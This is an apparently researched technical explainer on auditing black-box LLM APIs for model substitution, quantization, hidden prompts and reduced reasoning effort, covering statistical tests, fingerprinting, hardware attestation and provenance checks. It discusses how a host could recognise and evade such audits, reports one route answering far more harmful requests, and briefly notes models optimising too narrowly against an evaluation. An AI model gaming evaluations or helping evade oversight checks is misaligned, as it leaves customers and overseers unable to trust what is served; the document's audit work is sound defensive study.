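A host could learn to recognise Model Equality Testing, because few real customers ask for the continuation of the same Wikipedia fragment ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 prompts to the service only once. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times on the tester's own machine, where the host can't see the repetition. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The firm could instead use its own past requests, which would look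 even more ordinary.

To score an answer, the test uses the copy to rank every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely at each position in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens the answer used, so answers with less predictable words score higher.

The tester then finds where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores for that prompt. If the service runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, its positions, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, should spread evenly. A different model tends to produce words to which the copy assigns lower probability, which pushes the positions towards 1, while a lower temperature pushes them towards 0.

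Here is a small example with invented numbers. On the first prompt, the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the copy's 100 answers and ties with 2. The tester breaks the tie with a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.5:

r = (73 + 0.5 × 2) / 100 = 0.74

Four more prompts give 0.91, 0.62, 0.97 and 0.88. In order, the five positions are 0.62, 0.74, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.97, whereas five evenly spread ones would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps between the two lists, where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position:

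ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

ω² = 0.017 + 0.270 + 0.194 + 0.144 + 0.044 + 0.005 = 0.674

With five prompts and matching models, ω² exceeds about 0.45 only 5 per cent of the time, so the tester rejects H₀. Positions of 0.08, 0.33, 0.41, 0.79 and 0.86 would have given an ω² of 0.036, which is no evidence of a difference.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with Model Equality Testing, allowing each 100 calls to the service. They averaged each test's power over every share of replaced traffic, from none to all. Against 4-bit versions, average power was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for Model Equality Testing on Gemma, 0.59 and 0.50 on Mistral, and 0.64 and 0.63 on Llama. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

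The rank test is also less sensitive than Model Equality Testing to trivial formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on a live Hugging Face service, Model Equality Testing rejected it every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character out of alignment by one position. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent, close to the rank test's 19. They did not try the rank test against a host that knows how the test works and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose it.

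### Honest hosts also fail

Both tests compare the service with one particular copy of the model. Honest hosts choose their own temperatures, system prompts, repetition penalties and serving software, and a sensitive test detects all of these differences. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model. *AgentProv* reports that when a system prompt was added to genuine models, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected them 67 per cent of the time and the rank test did so 53 per cent of the time.

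*AgentProv* instead examines which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names. A system prompt changes this choice less easily than it changes a model's wording. The method had a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent and, in a separate comparison, distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

Faults in the serving software can have the same effect as a swap. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the genuine weights of Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On Moonshot's own service, all 1,286 of the model's tool calls in a benchmark were correctly formed, but the engineer described his own first results as "broken". Moonshot now offers hosts a set of checks for their installations. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, these include a mathematics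 benchmark with long answers, because short benchmarks can miss memory bugs and damage from quantization.

The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats five simple multiple-choice questions, for a total of 250 requests, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. It can show that two services behave differently, but the researchers accept that a test of this kind can't identify the cause. The cause could be a different model, a hidden prompt or an added search tool.

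Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, dealt with the problem by changing H₀. Their version says that *some* legitimate configuration of the model produced the answers, without saying which. The test uses the fact that a host's settings affect every answer, while a substitute that handles a tenth of the requests affects only those. For each answer it computes

z = S / √V

where S is how much more surprising the answer's tokens are to the copy than the copy would expect, and V is the variance of that surprise. The tester finds the single temperature that brings the z-scores of the whole batch closest to an average of zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings. Answers that still have a z above 3 are suspicious. The tester counts them and raises the alarm if there are more than a threshold, which was between five and eight in a batch of 200. Mei and colleagues set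 it by running the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest count that any of them would normally produce.

On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, costing at most 16 cents, the test had at least 69 per cent power in 13 of 16 settings to detect a host that replaced a tenth of its answers. On short answers, neither of the two older tests had any power to detect that rate of replacement when Mei and colleagues gave them the same tolerance for legitimate settings.

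The test counts weights at reduced precision as a legitimate configuration, so a customer who objects to quantization needs a different test. Hosts running 4-bit weights did pass on short answers. In one setting, the test almost never detected a host serving the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them answered by that release. It also flagged one endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

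### What audits of hosts and resellers have found

The worst reported results come from unofficial resellers of closed models. Nobody outside the developer can run a reference copy, so auditors use the developer's service as the standard. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't sell them. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. The team audited three resellers on eight models each and found that 11 of the 24 endpoints (46 per cent) resembled a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but poorly.

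Some of these findings look like fraud. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the model resembled a larger or newer one than the customer had ordered. GPT-4o-mini resembled GPT-4o at one reseller, GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5 at another, and Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash at two. A dishonest reseller has little reason to make such a substitution, so the identification method may be confusing closely related models. On test endpoints whose models Zhang and colleagues knew, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent and missed 5 per cent, while Model Equality Testing missed 19 per cent.

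The largest loss of quality was on endpoints that passed the identity check, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37 per cent through each of three resellers, even though the model at all three resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash. The similar scores suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but the researchers could not establish one.

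BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports far less substitution. Over two weeks in April 2026, 10 of 171 endpoints showed at least one sign of it, and only 2 of the 149 that BazaarLink tested often enough showed it repeatedly. BazaarLink is a vendor, and its public summary gives few details of the method. It ran fewer than four tests per endpoint on average, which would miss many hosts that substitute only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues studied three popular services in a part of the market where most operators hide their identity. Neither figure is a good estimate for resellers in general.

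Hosts of open models did better in October 2026, when Parikh checked 96 endpoints for 13 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. He identified the models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird", which cost $7.20 in total. The answers from 92 endpoints were closest to those of the advertised model.

One of the other four was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Of the 94 models in the comparison, 90 matched its answers better than Maverick did. When asked its name three times, it answered Gemma 4 twice. The billing provided further evidence, because each model divides text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, as Gemma 4's hosts do, while Maverick's hosts charge for 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the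 token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by 20 October the endpoint was gone from the marketplace.

A second endpoint, for Kimi K2.5, was probably running the right model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not determine what the remaining two were running. One was Mistral's own service, which may have been running a newer release under an older name, or the right model with a short prompt added.

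Parikh also compared each of the 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same model. Twenty-two differed significantly, but 18 of those were still closest to the advertised model. The 11 failures out of 31 in 2024 also came from comparing distributions, so they are more like these 22 than like the single proven swap.

### Subtle and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues argue that no software test is reliable against a host determined to cheat, partly because quantized models are very hard to recognise. They trained text classifiers to distinguish answers by four models from answers by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks often fail to reveal quantization as well. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 per cent at 8 bits. A customer might reasonably accept a loss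 that small, but some losses are larger. On a set of mathematics problems, the original Llama 3 8B scored 20.4 per cent and the 8-bit version 15.2.

A host can also replace only some of the answers. If it sends a fraction q of requests to another model with distribution A, the customer sees

Q = (1 − q)P + qA

Substituting this into the formula for the MMD gives

MMD(P, Q) = q² × MMD(P, A)

Replacing a fifth of the answers therefore leaves 4 per cent of the original distance, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect it. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a full-precision Llama's answers with answers from its 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution no more often than it would by chance.

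Mei and colleagues' results show that this objection is weaker than it was in 2025, at least when the substitute is a clearly different model. Some newer methods also estimate how much traffic a host has replaced. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calculates in advance how many requests an audit needs. Miao and colleagues fit a mixture of two models to the answers, and in simulations their estimates improved with more requests. But the fit assumes that every request has the same chance of going to the substitute. A host that sends only long or expensive requests to the substitute would pass an audit made up of short questions.

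The objection is most serious when the host can recognise an audit, which is easy when the test prompts are public. The firm's best defence is to draw test requests from its own work and mix them into its normal traffic. If the host then uses the right model for every request to avoid being caught, the firm gets the model it paid for.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues recommend checking the machine that runs the model instead of the model's answers. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware can sign a statement of what is running there, and anyone can check the signature.

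In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware first computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. It signs this hash together with a nonce, a number used only once so that nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. For each answer, the hardware then signs a second hash that covers the input, the output and the signed record of the model. A customer of an open model can hash the published file and compare the result with the signed hash of the weights. For a closed model, the customer needs a hash from the developer, and without one can only confirm that the file is the same as last time.

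Signing every answer separately would be slow, so the system combines the hashes of many records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. It signs only that hash. Each customer receives the few other hashes needed to recompute the signed hash from its own record, without seeing anyone else's text.

The protected area itself slows the model only a little. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. Throughput fell by 2.9 per cent with 64 requests at a time, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by 15 per cent with a single request. The wait for the first token rose by 9 per cent for a single request and 16 per cent under load. These figures are for a small model on one chip, whereas the largest models run across many.

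Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that the customer relies on the maker's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing or power use. The method also requires particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Cai and colleagues add that the serving software has to be open, since a signature on a program that nobody can inspect proves little. Attestation also needs the host's agreement, which the hosts most worth checking have the least reason to give.

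*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a design that works with ordinary GPUs. A small protected component checks the GPU's results before using them, with random numbers that the GPU never sees. The customer still has to trust that component's hardware and code, but not the GPU or its software.

### Recomputing or proving the answer

If the host cooperates, an auditor with the weights can also rerun part of the host's computation. *DiFR* (2025) removes the randomness of sampling by having the host and the auditor use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Nearly all of an honest host's tokens should then match the auditor's predictions, with occasional differences due to rounding. The method could distinguish 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A variant that uses the model's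 internal values as well as its text needed only two tokens.

Rounding complicates all such methods. *IMMACULATE* measures how far the host's run strays from a hypothetical perfect run at full precision. Rounding errors should produce small distances with a stable pattern, while a different model or heavy quantization should produce much larger ones. *VeriLLM* (2025) found a similar separation in practice when it compared the internal values of Qwen2.5-7B running on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. The values from the two chips agreed closely enough to confirm that the model was the same, and quantized versions could be told apart.

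Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't rerun it to check an answer. In principle, the host could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced the answer. These proofs have become much faster. In 2024, Gao and colleagues cited a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. But the proofs are still too slow for everyday requests. They also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas real services use faster, less exact arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* notes that the two versions can produce different results on long texts, and then an honest host cannot produce a proof.

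| Method | What the checker needs | Reported cost | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a protected GPU | A known hash of the weights, and open serving software | 3 to 15 per cent of throughput on a small model | The chip maker's keys, firmware and protection against leaks |
| Recomputation with a shared seed | The weights, the full prompt and the seed | Nothing extra for the host, but the checker must run the model | Whoever runs the reference copy |
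| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof from the host | About 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the prompt | The mathematics, and the host's link between its model's name and the weights it proves |

### What attested weights leave out

All of these methods apply only to a computation by a set of weights, but the served system also includes a router, filters and a system prompt. Signing each input and output can reveal some changes to these parts. If the host adds hidden instructions, the signed input won't match the text the firm sent, and if another model answers, the answer will lack a valid signature. A signature on the weights alone covers none of these parts, and even a signed answer doesn't show why a filter blocked the next request.

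A test of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in June 2026 shows how much a model's behaviour can differ between services that offer it under the same name. The tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google directly and through OpenRouter, at the same time, with the same system prompt and temperature. Eleven AI models graded the answers. The median share of answers graded as giving harmful help was 57 per cent through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google.

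The tester then compared two routes within OpenRouter, which OpenRouter labels as two different Google services. Both reported the same dated version of the model. On 25 requests, one route complied where the other refused, and the reverse never happened. Behaviour also changed over time. In five rounds of testing on that dated version over twelve days, the share of requests it explicitly agreed to was 57, 57, 35, 39 and then 19 per cent.

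These results cover one model on one marketplace, and most rounds used only one answer per request, so the exact figures are uncertain. The cause is also unknown. Switching off the safety filters that Google lets customers control made almost no difference, which leaves hidden instructions, other settings or different weights as possible explanations. Attestation could have shown whether the weights differed. If they were the same, the customer would still need signed records of the system prompt, the filters and the router's choices to find out why one route refused and the other complied.

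## Identifying and tracking a closed model

If the firm's assistant runs on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, the firm can compare the service's answers only with the service's earlier answers or with answers from the same model through another provider. A reseller's customer can compare against the developer's own service. A customer of the developer can compare against a cloud company that offers the same model, but a difference may reflect only how each company serves it.

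Both comparisons rely on a *fingerprint*, a pattern in a model's answers stable enough to identify the model or show that it has changed. A fingerprint used for identification should stay the same when someone adds a system prompt or lightly retrains the model, but one used for tracking should change in those cases. A method that works well for one purpose therefore tends to work badly for the other.

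### Answers to chosen questions

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) borrowed an idea from network security, where testers identify a computer's operating system by sending it odd packets and watching how it reacts. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way under any system prompt. Harmful requests work well because models word their refusals differently and a system prompt rarely changes the wording. Other useful prompts include "Who created you?", ethical questions, and sentences that mix several languages. From about 50 candidates, they used a search to pick the eight that worked best together.

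The tester sends the eight questions to the service. Software turns each question and its answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small neural network compares the result with a database of known models. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. The network identified the right model 95.3 per cent of the time from eight answers and 90 per cent from three, when tested with system prompts not used in training. Accuracy was 81 per cent for models added to the database after training. The network did worst on a Llama model, which it confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

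The published tool needs only eight short requests, but it performs poorly on recent models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test on 16 recent services, the tool wrongly rejected five genuine ones. In a second test, on five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, it rejected 19 of 30 genuine services and missed 14 of 60 substitutions. System prompts explain little of this, since the tool rejected three of the five models even without one. A more likely cause is that its network was trained on models from 2024 and earlier. None of those models had an effort setting, so these tests don't show how a change in effort would affect the tool.

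Fang and colleagues compared LLMmap with their own method, which uses obscure facts with numerical answers. Most models get famous facts right, and a model's answers about the most obscure ones vary between attempts. The method therefore uses facts between these extremes, on which a model repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. The tester puts questions about such facts to the developer's service, keeps those that get consistent answers, and asks them again to measure how often the genuine model's answers change. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer on 4.3 per cent of 681 questions. A service fails if its answers differ from the recorded ones significantly more often than the genuine model's do.

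The method detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms on the 16 genuine services. It also made no errors under the six combinations that had been difficult for LLMmap. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has the questions. Fang and colleagues checked 28 reseller endpoints, and seven failed, six of them for Claude models. The worst, sold as Opus 4.6, differed from the reference on 47.9 per cent of the questions.

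A failure does not show what caused it, so in their audit of resellers, Zhang and colleagues reported evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matched another specific model.

### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

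His full test has ten such requests, including a random letter, a favourite colour and a coin flip. Each comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. The tester sends each prompt 15 to 30 times and records how often each answer appears. For each prompt, the tester then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these frequencies and the reference model's, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the two models have no answer in common. The average over all prompts was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

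The tester has to choose a distance beyond which a service fails the test. At the distance where the two error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 per cent of impostors. With only 16 of the prompts, sent 15 times each, both rates were 9.5 per cent. Those 240 requests cost a few cents on the most expensive models and far less on most others. The whole survey of 165 models cost $34.44.

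These error rates come from comparing a service with itself. The same model on another host is a worse baseline. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and found a typical distance of 0.23. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service, which is almost the distance between two different models. If the firm has a record of its own service's past answers, that record is the better baseline.

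Bruckner used one system prompt throughout and did not test the effect of a hidden one. Fang and colleagues have some evidence on this from IRIS, a related method that also relies on biased random choices. IRIS rejected none of the five genuine services with no role in the system prompt, but it rejected 6 of the 25 genuine services whose prompt gave the model a role, such as customer support.

Reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Bruckner turned it off and excluded models that always reason, because a number given after reasoning comes from a different process than an immediate answer. He also excluded some flagship services that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word, since he could not rule out hidden reasoning. The firm can still record a reasoning model's answers at a fixed effort setting, but if those answers later change, the provider may have changed the reasoning effort without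 changing the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose the firm asks its model for a number between 1 and 100. It does this 200 times in September and 200 times in November, with the same wording and settings. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the expected count for each answer is the average of its counts in the two months.

| Answer | September | November | Expected | Contribution to χ² |
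|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84 | 58 | 71 | 4.76 |
| 37 | 56 | 50 | 53 | 0.34 |
| 57 | 36 | 62 | 49 | 6.90 |
| Any other number | 24 | 30 | 27 | 0.67 |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts O and expected counts E, each divided by E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For 42, this gives 13²/71 for September and the same for November, or 4.76 together. The total is 12.7. Four groups of answers and two months give (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3 degrees of freedom. An unchanged model would exceed 7.81 in 5 per cent of comparisons and reach 12.7 in about one in 200, so the answers have very probably changed.

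The firm should choose the groups before it sees November's answers, combining rare numbers so that every expected count is at least five. It should also run a null test by comparing the two halves of September's answers. If it repeats the test every night, it needs the correction for repeated checks. Answers to one prompt are weak evidence of identity, because two models can give the same number most often. When Bruckner used a single prompt, the error rate was 23 per cent.

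A higher temperature probably didn't cause the change. It would bring the counts for 42 and 57 closer together, but it would also raise the counts for the rare numbers a lot, and in the example those hardly moved. The cause could instead be new weights, a new system prompt, a different effort setting or a change in the serving software, but the counts don't show which.

### Token probabilities

A service that returns probabilities gives the same kind of information with far fewer requests. The method in Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester sends ten requests in each period and averages the results. The statistic is

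S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of tokens seen. The tester sets the threshold for S by shuffling labels, as in Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 modified versions of five small models. They measured how often a comparison with a changed model scored higher than one with the original. This happened 91.5 per cent of the time with their method and 67 per cent with Model Equality Testing, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

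The method reacts to a new system prompt or new hardware as well as to new weights, and its results don't distinguish between them. It can also miss a change that affects only later tokens. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times without altering how they begin. Lower effort could go undetected in the same way.

Researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

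Most services don't return the probabilities that this method needs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tried several closed services, and only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave usable probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a good substitute for services that return only text. The tester looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, because sampling divides the tokens' scores by the temperature. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the tied tokens go from 50–50 to about 51–49, which would take thousands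 of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the ratio between them becomes exp(0.05/0.01), or 148 to 1, and the second token almost disappears.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Later checks need only three answers to each. On modified versions of small models, this method was nearly as sensitive as using probabilities. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

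The method fails if the service hides its reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. The method also needs a temperature close to zero, which customers of GPT-6 Astra can't request. The firm could use it on some closed models, but would have to use one-word answers or factual questions for others.

### Whether one model comes from another

Some companies sell a modified version of another developer's model as their own. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer presents as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. He offers this as a statistical finding and does not accuse Writer of fraud. His fingerprint is a rough guide to ancestry in general, as it placed only 59.5 per cent of models in the right family. LLMmap did worse on a similar task in *Beyond QA Matching*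 (2026), where it ranked the true parent first for five of 22 modified models.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test specifically for ancestry. It needs only text, but the tester must be able to choose the prompts. The tester sends random prompts with no obvious continuation to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compares the first token of each answer. Because some agreement is normal between any two models, the tester checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent more than with every control.

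Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 380. The average rate is 0.42, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.42 × 0.58 × 2/1000) = 0.022. The gap of 0.08 is 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a link. The tester repeats the comparison for each control, correcting for multiple comparisons, and declares a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent than with every control.

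Across more than 600 open models, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's matches were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading closed models probably have. The statistics can't correct for a bad choice of controls. If a tester compares two independently built medical models using general-purpose controls, the two could look related simply because they discuss the same subject.

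An auditor who can't choose the prompts has less evidence. *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, ICML 2026) examines what such an auditor can learn from ordinary use of a service. Kim and Lee tested 182 variants from six model families, using a score based on the likelihood of whole answers. One returned log probability per token was enough to screen for descendants of a known model. The score ranked a true descendant above a similar non-descendant from the same family in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the comparison. It was unavailable if the service returned no probabilities, but comparing texts could still work when the auditor knew the prompts.

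The same evidence could not identify which descendant was running or reconstruct the family tree. One likely reason is that a likelihood gap measures how far a model has moved from its ancestor, but not in what direction. Two companies may fine-tune the same model for different purposes and produce models equally far from it, so their scores look alike. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the family tree, but it assumes the tester can submit any prompt together with any answer and get the probability of every token in that answer. Services that return probabilities usually do so only for text they have just generated.

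An adversarial system prompt also defeated Kim and Lee's screen, so a provider could use one to avoid detection. They recommend using the result to decide which services to investigate further, not as proof for enforcement. Nikolić and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they control the prompts and compare the suspected model with unrelated models. But they too assume that whoever modified the model was not trying to evade the test.

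### Names, version numbers and self-descriptions

The easiest evidence of identity to collect is the model name returned with each answer. A cryptographic signature would strengthen it only slightly. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) checked 187 videos whose files carried signed model names, and every name matched the model ordered. Such a signature proves that the vendor made the claim and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it can't show which weights ran or at what precision. Text services usually return names without a signature.

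A dated version number is more useful than an alias because it commits the provider to a specific version. If the model's behavior changes under that version number, a customer can at least ask the provider to explain why. But providers can also serve a new model under an old name. Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 endpoints with border inputs for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these matched a changelog notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who checked only the model name in their own code would have missed the change.

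Token counts are harder to interpret. Models that divide text in the same way should report the same counts for the same prompts, apart from a fixed number of extra tokens for hidden instructions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether this could identify a model's family. The test was right about all 12 pairs of models used to set its threshold. Of 12 new pairs, only six gave usable counts, partly because Gemini models often returned none. In four of those six pairs, both models came from the same family, and the test missed two of the four.

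The firm can still use token counts to track its own service. If the count for every prompt suddenly rises by 35 tokens, the provider has probably added a hidden instruction. If the change varies from prompt to prompt, the way text is split into tokens may have changed, and perhaps the model too. A reseller can rewrite the counts, so a steady count is weaker evidence of no change than a changed count is of a change.

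Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and that a Qwen model named DeepMind as its maker. Of the 42 models they tested, only one correctly gave its exact version. Models are often trained on text from other models, including statements about who made those models, and the host can put any name in the system prompt. Settings that users get a model to recite call for the same caution. A model's answers about its identity are still useful as part of a fingerprint, because it can repeat a false answer consistently enough for a tester to recognise the model.

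### Fingerprints and quality

A stable fingerprint does not prove that quality is stable. The probes are short, while the firm's repairs take many steps, so the probes would miss a fault that affects long inputs. A test with reasoning turned off can't detect a cut in reasoning. If a router sends easy requests to a fast model, "pick a number" tests only the fast model. The bug that made Claude Code discard earlier reasoning would also have left the underlying model's fingerprint unchanged.

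A changed fingerprint does not prove that quality has fallen, since a trivial update or a new graphics chip can trigger the most sensitive methods. Using log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found one case in which the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the service had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

The firm will learn most by running a fingerprint alongside its 200 programs. If the fingerprint changes the same night repairs start to fail, something in the provider's system probably changed, and the firm has a date to give the provider. If repairs fail while the fingerprint stays the same, the firm should first check its own software and the coding assistant, then the effort setting. If only the fingerprint changes, the firm should record the date and run its test set for several more nights before complaining.

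## Testing for reduced effort and effects of load

If repairs fail while the fingerprint stays the same, and the firm's own software works correctly, the next thing to examine is how much the model reasons. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its visible answer, and providers usually hide most of them. These steps are ordinary tokens that take time and computation to produce, so a provider can save computation by shortening them, without changing the weights. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation from OpenAI and Google showing that both companies charge customers for these tokens at the output rate.

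### What extra reasoning is worth

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots the models' scores against reasoning effort. The curves are steeper for some tasks than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, had a best score of 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. Comparisons with a rival model in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) put its score at medium effort at about 51.9, so a customer who dropped to medium would have lost less than two points. Extra work can raise scores much more on harder problems. On ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Sol succeeded 24.9 per cent of the time with a two-hour limit and 33.7 per cent with six hours.

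Higher effort can also lower a model's results. OpenAI found this on a test that gave models five hours to improve a small language model, where higher effort sometimes led them to optimise too narrowly against the evaluation.

Several parties can choose the point on the curve. Users can pick an effort level, but many keep the product's default, which Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in March 2026. A router may choose for each message. The available models and effort levels also depend on the customer's plan. When GPT-5.6 launched, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use Sol in ordinary chat at medium effort and above, while free users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got a smaller model called Terra. Codex subscribers could also choose "ultra", which by default runs four agents in parallel and raised Sol's score on a set of command-line tasks from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent.

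Service tiers are supposed to affect speed, which is how OpenAI advertises priority processing in its API and fast mode in Codex. If priority customers also get better answers, the tier is affecting quality too.

The name of an effort level doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. OpenAI notes in the system card that the length of a model's reasoning may change during training even when the requested effort stays the same. The firm therefore has to measure how much reasoning the "high" setting produces.

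### Measuring the whole curve

In September, the firm should run its 200 programs at every effort level, setting the level explicitly each time. It should record the pass rate, the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports, and the delay, then repeat the test in November. It should not use published curves in place of its own September results. OpenAI says it keeps changing its models after launch, and that scores from recent versions may differ slightly from those it published earlier.

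If the provider has only cut reasoning effort, the relationship between reasoning tokens and pass rate stays the same. November's "high" setting would then match September's "medium" in both, and a higher setting would restore the lost repairs unless the provider had capped that as well. If the pass rate has fallen but the model uses as many reasoning tokens as before, less reasoning can't explain the drop, and the firm should look for a smaller model, lower-precision weights, a new system prompt or a fault.

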